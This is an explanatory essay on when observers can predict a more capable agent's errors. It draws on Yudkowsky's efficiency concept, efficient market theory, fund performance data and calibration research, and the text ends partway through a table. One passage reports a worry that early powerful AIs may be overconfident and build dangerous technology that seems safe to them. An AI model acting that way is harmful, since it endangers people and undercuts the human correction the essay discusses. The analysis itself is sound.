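# Epistemic and instrumental efficiency: when people cannot predict a more capable agent's errors

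## What does it mean for an agent to be efficient relative to an observer?

An agent is anything that forms estimates and picks actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. It is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict which way its estimates will err, and instrumentally efficient if the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the safety of advanced AI, set out the idea in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment. His example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Nobody knows the exact number, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms every person on every cognitive problem, may not know it either. Its estimate will be off by some amount, but Yudkowsky argues that we should not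 expect it to be 10% too high. If we had good grounds for that belief, the AI could use them to correct its estimate.

Arbital closed in 2017, and the team behind the forum LessWrong later moved its pages there. In their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, they recommend the page on efficiency, remarking that "smarter than you" is vague, whereas never making a mistake that you could predict is more specific. The specific claim is also easier to refute, because it takes only one person who can repeatedly predict one kind of mistake.

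### The two definitions

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates, meaning a tendency to be too high or too low. Suppose an agent estimates the hydrogen content of a thousand stars and misses by about 20% each time. If the observer can find no pattern in which estimates are too high and which are too low, the errors are random to that observer, and the agent is efficient relative to that observer even though every estimate is wrong. If the observer can say beforehand that the estimates will be too high, for all the stars or for some recognizable kind of star, the agent is not efficient. Random error remains at any level of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties at the atomic scale grow until they make large-scale motion unpredictable,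 and no amount of thinking removes them. A forecaster who gives probabilities can also be calibrated, which means that among the cases given probability p, a share p turn out true.

Instrumental efficiency concerns choices and is defined in terms of utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies an agent's preferences. A strategy's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility under one consistent set of beliefs and preferences. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy achieves at least as much utility or expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. The two kinds of efficiency correspond to two kinds of rationality in Yudkowsky's earlier *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*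 Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values.

Neither kind of efficiency requires ideal rationality. An ideally rational agent draws every conclusion its evidence supports and finds the best action open to it, however long the computation takes. A boundedly rational agent falls short of this because it has limited time, memory and computing power. Every physical machine is bounded, so nobody will ever build an ideally rational agent. But a bounded agent can make many errors and still be efficient relative to an observer, as long as the observer, who is also bounded, cannot predict them.

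### Observer, domain and preferences

A claim that a program is efficient must specify, among other things, an observer. In Yudkowsky's chess example, an ordinary person should regard a modern chess program as efficient because it will not make any mistake that this person can understand as a mistake. However, an international grandmaster with hours to study the position may have a better move to propose.

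The claim also needs a domain, the class of questions or decisions that it covers. Deference, the practice of adopting someone else's opinion, needs one too. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out that you defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. It matters where the domain's boundary is drawn. Anyone can work through all the possibilities of tic-tac-toe on paper. In *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky mentions a variation with many more strategies, in which one plays a human opponent who might be distracted or bribed. A program that plays the paper game perfectly may overlook all of these extra strategies. Yudkowsky calls an agent "efficient" without qualification only when it is efficient relative to all of humanity across all domains.

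Claims about instrumental efficiency need a third parameter, the agent's own preferences. A standard example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. By its standard, a plan is a mistake if it yields fewer paperclips than one a person could think of in five minutes, but not because it ruins a city. Efficiency therefore gives people no reason to let such an agent decide for them. Dorst and colleagues define deference as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions in place of your own, and they compare it to a power of attorney. Unlike an attorney, who works for the client's ends, an instrumentally efficient agent works for its own.

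Efficiency also requires more than greater accuracy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours (the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* gives a short version). An agent's beliefs can be more likely to be true than ours even if it has an obvious bias. Suppose an agent's estimates are always 10% too high, while a person's own guesses are off by half in either direction. The person should prefer the agent's estimate to their own guess, but once they learn of the bias, they should divide the estimate by 1.1. The agent is more accurate than the person, but it is not efficient relative to them, because efficiency means that the person can't improve on the agent's estimates.

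### Better information or better reasoning

An observer may foresee an agent's error by reasoning better than the agent or by knowing something the agent does not. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) similarly attributes the imperfection of our beliefs to limited evidence and to our failure to always respond to it in the best way. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) builds a theory of advice on this distinction, using the example of a weather forecaster. Deferring to her entirely means trusting both her information and her judgment, defined as how she forms opinions from that information. If she is drunk, her judgment fails even if she has plenty of data. She could also be sober and reason well, but put the chance of rain at 5% because she does not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds.

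Elga writes the two attitudes as formulas. Let P be the observer's probabilities, P′ the advisor's, and H any proposition. The observer treats the advisor as an "expert" if

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H),

so that the observer, on learning the advisor's probability, simply takes it over. A "guru" is an advisor whose judgment the observer trusts completely but who may lack some information, X, that the observer holds. For a guru the rule becomes

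P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X).

Here the observer adopts the probability the advisor would assign after hearing X. The cloud-seeder, for example, believes what the forecaster would believe if she heard about the seeding.

On a literal reading of Yudkowsky's definition, the sober forecaster is not efficient relative to Elga, since he can predict that her estimate is too low. Yet her reasoning is sound, and one sentence from him would remove the bias, whereas it would not fix her drunk counterpart's impaired reasoning. A claim of efficiency therefore has to specify what information the agent gets, or it confuses being well informed with reasoning well. Yudkowsky does require that an epistemically efficient agent can always learn a model of the world at least as predictive as any that people use. This covers much general knowledge, but not particular facts hidden from the agent, such as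 which side of a coin faces up in someone's closed hand. A person who outpredicts an AI by using news it never received has found a gap in its information, and would have to give it the same news to find out whether its reasoning is also worse.

Elga also thinks that total deference is rarely reasonable, even toward a good advisor. He will share the forecaster's confidence that it will snow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. Because we are never certain that we can pick out good advisors, even a perfect one doesn't deserve absolute trust. The same caution applies to efficiency, because an agent can be efficient relative to people who have no good reason to think it is. An observer who sees an absurd-looking estimate has to weigh the chance of having missed something against the chance that the machine is broken.

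### The ladder of relative ability

In Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, Yudkowsky places efficiency on a scale that mostly compares an AI with people within one domain. Most of his examples come from computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing that its human operators cannot do | chess in 1966, against a master |
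| Infrahuman | definitely weaker, with some surprising moves | chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | wins some, loses some | chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | performs like exceptionally competent people | chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | always wins | chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice adds nothing | chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | far above the human level, or wins in ways that people do not understand | Go in 2017, first signs |
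| Optimal | nothing could do better | checkers in 2007 |

The date when chess engines became efficient is uncertain. Yudkowsky bases it on signs that teams of a person and an engine were starting to lose to engines alone, but the claim is marked on the page as needing a citation, and the support noted there is little more than a web search that found no recent news of such team play. He is stricter on his main page about efficiency, where he says that chess programs are far better than any human player but not yet so advanced that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. The two passages also use slightly different tests. If a person could reliably recognize an engine's blunders, they could veto them, and the team would beat the engine. But a person who spots a few real blunders and mistakes many more good moves for blunders will make the team no better, and may well make it worse.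 So evidence that human advice is useless on balance does not prove that nobody ever sees a real error.

Yudkowsky warns that these levels do not always come in this order. People learn perfect tic-tac-toe after a little practice, so a program that plays it perfectly is optimal, and efficient relative to everyone, but not superhuman, because it can only draw against a trained person. In rich domains, where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions, an AI may be strongly superhuman and still have weak spots in which it makes moves that human masters can see are wrong. "Superhuman" describes results over many games, so a program that wins 99 games in 100 can be superhuman yet inefficient, because it loses the other game to a blunder that any club player could have predicted.

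An optimal player is efficient relative to any observer with the same information, because its play cannot be improved. An agent that is efficient relative to all people need not be optimal, because it may still make errors that no person can see. People are also poor judges of how much room for improvement remains. Yudkowsky quotes a remark from Go players who had thought they were one or two stones (the game's unit of handicap) below God, and who revised this to three or four after playing the program AlphaGo.

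### The self-correction argument

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an agent to reach efficiency in a rich domain is a proof by contradiction, which the star example already contains. Suppose an observer can predict that an agent's estimates will be 10% too high. The observer inferred this from some information, and a sufficiently capable agent can follow the same reasoning and discover the bias. It would then divide its estimates by 1.1 before giving them, so they would not be 10% too high and the observer's prediction would be false. The same argument applies to instrumental efficiency. If a person can think of a better strategy, so can the agent, and the agent would have chosen it.

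A commenter on the Arbital page reduces this argument to two assumptions, that an AI will not knowingly stay biased and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the remaining error in its predictions. Together they imply that a superintelligence is efficient at every task. But if "superintelligence" means a system that beats every person at every cognitive problem, including predicting its own errors, then efficiency is already part of the definition, and the argument does not help us decide whether a particular machine meets it. Being better than people on average at finding errors would not be enough either. A proofreader who catches more misprints than a colleague can still miss some that the colleague catches.

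If we don't define the agent as efficient, the argument must assume that the agent can represent whatever the observer notices, looks for it, and acts on what it finds.

Epistemic efficiency first requires that an agent be able to represent the relevant patterns, because it cannot correct for a pattern it cannot express. Yudkowsky accepts that we would make better predictions than the agent if our space of hypotheses were usefully wider, sometimes containing the truth when the agent's did not. Instrumental efficiency likewise requires that the agent be able to conceive of any useful strategy that people can.

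A commenter on *Tim Hua's Shortform* considers how likely a patient with crushing chest pain is to have a raised level of troponin, a protein that doctors measure in the blood. He expects that for any such class of questions there is a procedure by which an agent could become efficient. Presumably the agent would collect past cases, compare its estimates with the results, and correct for the difference. But it needs to obtain the cases and use computing power on them, and there are more classes of question than any bounded agent can check. A person who cares about one of them may therefore find the agent's error before the agent does.

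The last premise, that the agent acts on what it finds, fails for corporations. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive or drops some other policy that many traders had known for years was a mistake. The mistake lasted because the traders who knew about it could not profit from correcting it. Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not efficient. An AI may face a different obstacle to correcting its errors. Hua worries that early powerful AIs will be overconfident and will build dangerous technology that seems safe to them. One commenter replies with the self-correction argument that an agent capable enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct for it. Another commenter agrees that the agent would notice, but doubts that it could fix the fault without losing more in its other abilities than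 it gained. The first reply seems right about stated probabilities, which the agent could correct with arithmetic. It is less convincing when overconfidence is built into how the agent plans and acts, because the agent would then have to modify itself.

All three premises can be tested, because chess and Go programs, forecasting systems and language models all make errors that people can try to predict.

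## How far does the efficient market hypothesis carry over to a single agent?

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that asset prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to earn unusual profits. Yudkowsky takes it as his main analogy for epistemic efficiency. On Arbital he restricts the analogy to short-term prices in heavily traded markets, such as the market for shares in the large American companies in the S&P 500. He argues that nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in these prices over a month. The prices may be wrong, and may fall sharply when traders find out, but nobody can reliably tell beforehand which ones will fall. Yudkowsky thinks we should be at least as skeptical of someone who claims to improve on an efficient agent's estimates as a believer in the hypothesis would be of an uncle who boasts that he foresaw a rise in General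 Motors stock.

A commenter on the same page describes a trading game in which all the other players seemed efficient relative to the commenter. The market might well be wrong, and a bet might make money, but the commenter was certain to lose on average by betting.

### Why well-anticipated prices move unpredictably

The causes of prices, such as harvests and interest rates, are partly predictable, so one might expect the prices to be predictable too. The economist Paul Samuelson proved that good prediction has the opposite effect. Samuelson (1965, reprinted 2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, deduced from a general model that the next change in a price is uncorrelated with earlier changes. The argument is simplest for a futures contract, an agreement to buy something at a later date for a price fixed now. Let S be the price of wheat on the delivery date,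 Φₜ the information available on day t, and Fₜ the futures price on that day. Suppose traders set the futures price at the expected value of S given what they know:

Fₜ = E(S | Φₜ).

On the next day they will do the same with more information. The price that they should expect today for tomorrow is therefore

E(Fₜ₊₁ | Φₜ) = E( E(S | Φₜ₊₁) | Φₜ ) = E(S | Φₜ) = Fₜ.

The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations. Under this law, what you expect today equals the average of what you might expect tomorrow, taken over everything you might learn by then. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value.

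Suppose wheat for June delivery will be worth either $5 or $7 a bushel, with equal probability, depending on a crop report due on Tuesday. The well-anticipated price on Monday is $6, and nobody can foresee whether it will rise or fall on Tuesday. If Monday's price were $5.50, traders who knew the odds would gain 50 cents a bushel on average by buying, and their purchases would push the price toward $6.

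The equations also hold if F is one agent's estimate of S. An agent that expects to raise its estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Its error, S − Fₜ, averages zero for any observer who knows only part of Φₜ, as epistemic efficiency requires. An observer who knows something outside Φₜ, like Elga with his secret cloud-seeding, may still predict the error. The proof assumes that working out the expected value takes the agent no time or effort, so it does not cover a market over mathematical claims, whose truth is already settled but still has to be computed.

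Share prices do not quite fit this model, because they must drift upward to reward investors for waiting and bearing risk. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, starts from the point that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales. The standard remedy is to subtract the normal return. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, requires only that the difference between the actual and expected return average zero. He calls this a "fair game" and distinguishes it from a random walk, in which the whole probability distribution of returns stays the same whatever has happened before. In a fair game, traders may know that a court ruling next week will move a share price sharply, as long as they do not know which way. Likewise, an observer who can foresee only the size of an agent's errors, not their direction, has not found an inefficiency.

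### Efficient with respect to which observer?

Fama's basic definition is that a market is efficient if its prices "fully reflect" all available information. He concedes that this is too general to test, and he divides the tests by the kind of information they use:

- **Weak form:** prices reflect the history of past prices.
- **Semi-strong form:** prices also reflect other public information, such as announcements of earnings and stock splits.
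- **Strong form:** prices reflect even information to which some investors have monopolistic access.

Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* adds that past prices cost almost nothing to observe, while prices can reflect everything public only if people do a great deal of costly analysis of accounts, competitors and industries. Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms, and limited evidence against the strong form. He treated the full hypothesis as an extreme null hypothesis that he did not expect to be literally true, and used the three forms to find the level of information at which it fails.

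Each form of the hypothesis concerns an observer with different information. The weak form concerns someone who has only price charts, the semi-strong form someone who reads everything public, and the strong form an insider. Fama likewise holds that disagreement between investors makes a market inefficient only if some of them can consistently make better evaluations of the available information than market prices reflect.

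Burton Malkiel's 1992 definition, quoted in Franzoni's (2026) lecture slides, makes efficiency relative to particular information. A market is efficient with respect to some information if revealing it to all participants would leave prices unchanged. This suggests testing an agent by telling it what you know and seeing whether its estimate changes, but an agent that ignores all advice would pass. Malkiel also requires that nobody can make economic profits by trading on the information. This second condition excludes the agent that ignores advice, because someone with the information could profit by betting against its errors.

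Under Michael Jensen's 1978 definition, prices in an efficient market reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. If an investor can predict a price rise of 0.1% but pays 0.2% to trade, the market is still efficient. Yudkowsky's definition has no allowance for costs, so an error that an observer can predict counts against an agent's efficiency even if it is too small to be worth correcting.

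Observers also differ in what they can compute from the same information. In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (2011), Jasmina Hasanhodzic, Andrew Lo and Emanuele Viola call a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. They study traders who remember a fixed number of past observations. Suppose a price moves up, up, down, down, and repeats this pattern forever. A trader who remembers only the last move cannot predict the next one, because a move in either direction is followed by a rise half the time and a fall half the time. A trader who remembers the last two moves can predict every step. After two moves in the same direction the price always reverses, and after a reversal it always moves the same way once more. The market is therefore efficient with respect to the first trader's memory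 but not the second's, although both see the same prices.

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola also let trades affect prices in their model. They show that when traders with a short memory exploit every pattern they can see, their trades can create new patterns, and a trader with a longer memory can use these to earn more than was possible at the start. Similarly, if an agent's developers remove every bias that a simple check detects, the corrections could leave or introduce a more complicated bias that only a more capable observer can find.

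### Can fund managers predict the errors?

Professional fund managers have strong incentives to find errors in prices, and their results are public. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, compares active funds, which choose their own investments, with indices in its SPIVA ("S&P Indices Versus Active") scorecards. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Results vary over short periods, and the figure was 54% in the first half of 2025 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2025*, 2025). But there were only three years in the scorecards' 25-year history when most of these funds beat the index (Ganti, *Measuring the Managers*, 2026).

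Fees explain only part of this. *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) reports that over the ten years to the end of 2025, 86% of large-company mutual funds trailed the index after fees and 78% trailed it before fees. These figures count every fund that closed or merged as a failure, whatever its returns. The publisher also earns money from its indices, so an outside check is useful. Morningstar, a firm that rates funds, compares active funds in Europe with actual index funds, which also charge fees. Its *European Active/Passive Barometer* (Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate, 2026) puts the success rate of active equity funds at 28.4% over one year and 11.9% over ten.

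Even so, poor average results do not prove that prices are efficient. Before costs, all the investors in a market together earn the market's return, so after costs the average investor must trail it, however many errors the prices contain. A few skilled managers could still be finding errors at everyone else's expense, but if so, the same managers should keep winning. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the large-company funds that were in the top half in 2021. Only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, fewer than the 6.25% expected if each year were a coin toss, which the researchers read as a sign of luck. However, of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about double the 25% expected by chance. Skill could explain this, but so could a preference for a type of share that did well throughout the period.

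The domain also matters, though the ten-year record gives less reason than recent results to think that prices in emerging markets are easier to outguess. Only 38% of the funds that invest in these markets trailed their index in the first half of 2026, but over ten years 88% of such mutual funds trailed after fees and 70% before fees.

Academic researchers are another class of observer. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics of shares that earlier studies had found to predict returns. Portfolios built on these predictions had returns 26% lower in later data than in the data the original studies used, and 58% lower after the studies were published. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, which means testing so many patterns that some look predictive by chance. They attribute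 the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

By these figures, the researchers had mostly found real patterns. If risk does not explain the returns, the market was therefore not efficient relative to the researchers, at least before costs. Publication weakened the patterns without removing them. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* tests both explanations and finds that the year of publication alone accounts for 30% of the variation in how much performance declines. The decline grew by five percentage points with each later year of publication. Faster correction by traders or more data mining by researchers could explain this growth, but the other important variables relate directly to data mining.

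### When an apparent error is not an error

Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of what the price should be. Fama points out that any test of market efficiency therefore also tests an assumption about expected returns, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. If some shares return 12% a year while others return 8%, the market may have underpriced the first group, or investors may demand the extra 4 percentage points because those shares fall in recessions, when people most need money.

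In the institutional scorecard by Ganti and colleagues, for example, only 19% of mutual funds holding intermediate-term bonds from sound borrowers trailed their benchmark over ten years before fees, but 56% trailed it after fees. These percentages alone don't show whether the managers found errors in bond prices and kept most of the gains as fees, or bought riskier bonds than the benchmark contains and earned the usual higher return for the extra risk.

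Judging whether an agent is efficient requires assumptions about its goals, just as judging whether a market is efficient requires a model of risk. A homeowner who buys insurance loses money on average, but this need not be a mistake, because the owner may care more about avoiding ruin than maximizing wealth. The same problem arises with estimates if the agent cares how people use them. A flood forecaster who thinks that underestimates lead to deaths while overestimates only waste sandbags may deliberately report high figures. An observer would find the reports biased upward, even if the forecaster's private beliefs were unbiased.

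This makes efficiency too easy to defend, because one can excuse any bad choice by inventing a goal that it serves. A commenter on the Arbital page gives about a 40% chance that Google Maps directions that look stupid really are stupid, and doubts that any reasonable definition of the program's goals would make its directions impossible to improve on. Observers can guard against such excuses by specifying the goal before they look at the choices. This is simple in chess, where the rules define winning, but much harder for a system whose goals people have to infer from its behavior.

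### Who pays for the search?

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that perfectly efficient markets are impossible if information costs anything. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and new information would not reach prices. A market can therefore reach equilibrium only if prices contain enough error to repay the people who look for it.

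The investment writer Swedroe argues in *Active Managers Keep Losing as Passive Investing Grows* that this error has not grown as more investors buy index funds and stop doing research. In 1998, when index funds held less than 10% of managed assets, about 20% of active funds earned statistically significant returns beyond what their risk would explain. Index funds have grown enormously since, and he now puts the proportion at under 2%. This is consistent with Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, which concerns a market in which nobody does research. The investors who stopped may have been the least skilled, and those who remain may be enough to keep prices accurate.

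A single agent avoids the incentive problem because it receives the whole benefit of correcting its own beliefs. But finding errors still takes computing power. If removing an error would gain the agent one dollar but finding it would cost two, the agent does better to leave the error alone. We should therefore expect a bounded agent that manages its effort well to have most of its remaining errors in questions that matter little to it.

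### Errors that people can see but not correct

Traders correct a pricing error only if they can profit from doing so. The usual way to profit from a price that is too high is to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* describes New York Stock Exchange rules under which the lender kept the proceeds of the sale and paid no interest on them. Under such rules, a short seller makes money only if the share's total return, including dividends, is below zero. Suppose that similar shares return 8% a year and pessimists correctly predict 2% for this one. They know that it is overpriced but would lose 2% by selling it short. Its price can stay too high as long as enough optimists are willing to hold it. In McLean and Pontiff's related data, trading on the predictors earned more in shares that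 are hard to trade or have a large company-specific risk, where errors are harder to correct.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) distinguishes efficient prices from inexploitable markets. A price is efficient relative to you if you cannot know that it is too high or too low. A market is inexploitable if you cannot gain from its errors, even if you can see them. In his housing example, you may be right that a city's houses are overpriced, but you cannot sell a house short. You are also unlikely to find one that is much too cheap, because other buyers who understand the market would already have bought it.

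Evidence that nobody profits from an agent's errors is therefore weak evidence that nobody can predict them. No one can take money from a weather program that never accepts bets, even if it predicts rain every day in the desert. We can more safely conclude that an agent is not efficient relative to people who repeatedly win bets against it by predicting its errors, if luck does not explain their winnings.

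Being impossible to exploit does not guarantee good choices either. Suppose Ann and Ben must both agree to any deal. One deal gives Ann $3 and costs Ben $1, and another gives Ben $3 and costs Ann $1. If they consider each deal separately and cannot compensate each other, Ben will refuse the first and Ann the second. Nobody can drain money from the pair, but accepting both deals would have made each of them $2 richer.

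### Why prices are no model of instrumental efficiency

Yudkowsky argues that asset markets offer no model for instrumental efficiency, because they price things and do not choose between strategies. For example, he says nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market to get a design for a thorium-fueled nuclear power plant cooled by liquid fluoride salts, let alone a design so good that we could dismiss any engineer who claimed to have a better one.

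A market can help compare plans that people have already proposed. For example, a company could run two markets in its shares, one where trades count only if the chief executive stays and one where they count only if the chief executive leaves. If the price is higher in the second market, traders think the company would be worth more under someone else. But a person has to propose each option, and a market that correctly prices ten poor reactor designs will not produce a new one.

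Corporations do choose strategies, so some people have compared them to superintelligences. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison because corporations are not efficient, even by a standard of their own such as discounted future profits. A badly managed company can also have a well-priced share. If the share price jumps when the company dismisses a bad chief executive, the earlier low price may still have been an excellent estimate, because investors had assumed that the bad management might continue. A trader who buys a few shares does not change the management. An investor could buy enough shares to replace it, but this takes much more money and persuasion than correcting a price.

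Yudkowsky adds that economic theory never predicted that corporations would be instrumentally efficient. If they were, we could get the best reactor design that people can imagine just by writing a good enough contract with a corporation. Economic histories describe many obvious corporate mistakes, and readers accept these accounts more readily than they would accept a claim of a large, lasting, predictable error in short-term share prices. Most corporations do not even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as a project's completion date. One commenter asks why not, since a company that gained from them should eventually outcompete the rest. Their limited use suggests either that they help less than their supporters think or that managers have reasons to avoid them.

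Another commenter accepts that corporations are inefficient but doubts that this matters much. The commenter thinks that getting AI systems to pursue the right goals remains the same kind of problem even when a system is better than people in every way, and that many solutions for AI would also work for organizations. According to a reply, efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power, though it is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. The last point seems right, because corporations accomplish things that no individual could, and can do great harm, while making mistakes that outsiders notice. An AI system could likewise be powerful or dangerous long before it was efficient.

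### Competing traders and a single agent

The comparison with markets supports some expectations about a single agent much better than others.

| In a market | In a single agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Traders cannot predict the direction of the next surprise | An observer cannot predict the direction of an error | Yes, if the agent uses its information well |
| Efficiency depends on the trader's information and computing power | Efficiency depends on the observer's | Yes |
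| A verdict of "mispriced" needs a model of risk | A verdict of "mistaken" needs a model of the agent's goals | Yes |
| Remaining errors must repay the people who search | The agent keeps the gain but pays for computing | In part |
| Known errors last where nobody can profit from them | Known biases last where the agent cannot change itself | In part |
| Rivals correct each other's errors | The agent or its developers must find them | No |
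| Prices do not design plans | The agent must find and choose plans | No |

The most serious difference between a market and a single agent is that the agent has no competing traders to correct its errors. In a market, traders who judge badly lose money and have less influence on prices afterward, while those who judge well can bet more. Traders also come from many firms and use different methods, so one can notice what another has missed. Running a thousand copies of the agent would not reproduce this competition, because the copies would share most of its blind spots, so even a large majority of them could be wrong in the same direction.

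Someone who discovers that a share is underpriced can buy it, which moves the price toward the correct value even if the buyer explains the discovery to nobody. This gives us good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know of a large error in the price of a heavily traded share, because if the error were visible and easy to trade on, somebody would probably have traded it away. A person who sees an error in an AI's estimate usually has no comparable way to change it. Unless the developers collect and use such corrections, the error will last until the agent finds it without help.

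## How can "no observer can find an error" be made precise?

An agent with no rivals to correct it has to find its own errors, and we can say that it has finished only if we first list the checks it must pass. The simplest check is calibration: in the long run, it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid described it this way in 1982, in a passage that Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote. Write x for everything on record about a day when the forecast is made, y for the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't) and p(x) for the forecast. Perfect calibration then means that

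E(y | p(x) = v) = v

for every value v that the forecaster uses.

### A calibrated forecaster with a predictable bias

Suppose the wind blows from the west on half of all days and from the east on the other half, and it rains on 80% of west-wind days and 20% of east-wind days. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of all days. But an observer who knows this pattern and checks the wind each morning can tell that the forecast is 30 percentage points too low in a west wind and 30 points too high in an east wind. The forecaster is not efficient relative to this observer, but may be efficient relative to someone who never checks the wind.

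Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is the ideal predictor that knows every true probability. Calibration does not distinguish the two, so we also need a measure of accuracy such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Foster and Hart (2023) consider a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster correctly gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

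In the wind case, the constant forecast also scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% in a west wind and 20% in an east wind scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on either kind of day. This 0.16 comes from variation the wind does not explain. It is not evidence of bias, because an observer who knows only the wind cannot reduce it.

### The observer as a class of tests

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), out of concern about discrimination. A bank could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but they harm the members whom the bank could have identified as likely to repay.

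Multicalibration is defined for a collection C of groups of cases, which may overlap. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, after setting aside at most a share α of S, the members that receive each prediction v have an average true probability within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C. If C consists of all days, west-wind days and east-wind days, the constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on all days but is off by 0.3 on each of the other two groups.

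A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group be close to the average outcome. Suppose a predictor gives half of a set of fair coins a 100% chance of heads and the rest a 0% chance. Its average prediction is 50%, so it meets this condition for the whole set, but it is badly calibrated. An observer who reads the individual predictions knows that every 100% is too high.

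The collection C represents the observer and contains the groups that the observer can recognize. If the observer ignores the weather entirely, C contains only the group of all days. An observer with a barometer and a good memory has a much larger C, so it is harder for a forecaster to be efficient relative to that observer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest defining C by computing power, for example as all the groups that a small decision tree can pick out. At the upper end, they consider every group that any reasonably sized circuit could identify.

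C must contain only groups that the observer can recognize beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten winter days in city A and 20% for each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecaster was too pessimistic about her two sunny days, which were as sunny as those in B. But nobody could have picked out those two days in advance. With hindsight, one can always find cases in which an agent's estimates were too high. They are evidence of a predictable bias only if something known at the time set them apart.

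### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approach the problem from cryptography. A set of predictions also describes an imaginary world, in which each outcome happens with exactly the predicted probability. An observer receives a case together with an outcome, and must judge whether the outcome came from the real world or from the imaginary one. If no judge in the test class can tell, the observations do not refute the predictions. Formally, let A be a judge that answers 0 or 1, let y be the real outcome and let ỹ be an outcome drawn with probability p(x). The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of judges, up to a tolerance ε, if for every judge in the class

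| Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1] | ≤ ε.

For yes-or-no outcomes, telling the two worlds apart is equivalent to predicting an error. Let c(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), the change in the judge's answer when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. The difference inside the bars equals E[c(x)(y − p(x))], which is large only if c tends to be positive where the predictions are too low and negative where they are too high. Anyone who can tell the two worlds apart can therefore predict the direction of the errors with hardly any extra computing.

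A predictor can be efficient even when outcomes are not random. Dwork and colleagues suppose that half of all cases are certain to turn out 1 and the other half 0, but that no efficient computation can guess which is which. Predicting 50% for every case is then the best that anyone with limited computing power can do. This predictor is efficient relative to all such observers, even though each prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

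An observer's ability to find errors also depends on its access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. They distinguish four levels of access, and for each they bound the size of a predictor that can pass the audit.

| Level | What the board can see | Size of a predictor that can pass |
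|---|---|---|
| No access | patients' files and outcomes | about s/ε² |
| Sample access | also the prediction for each of these patients | about s/ε² |
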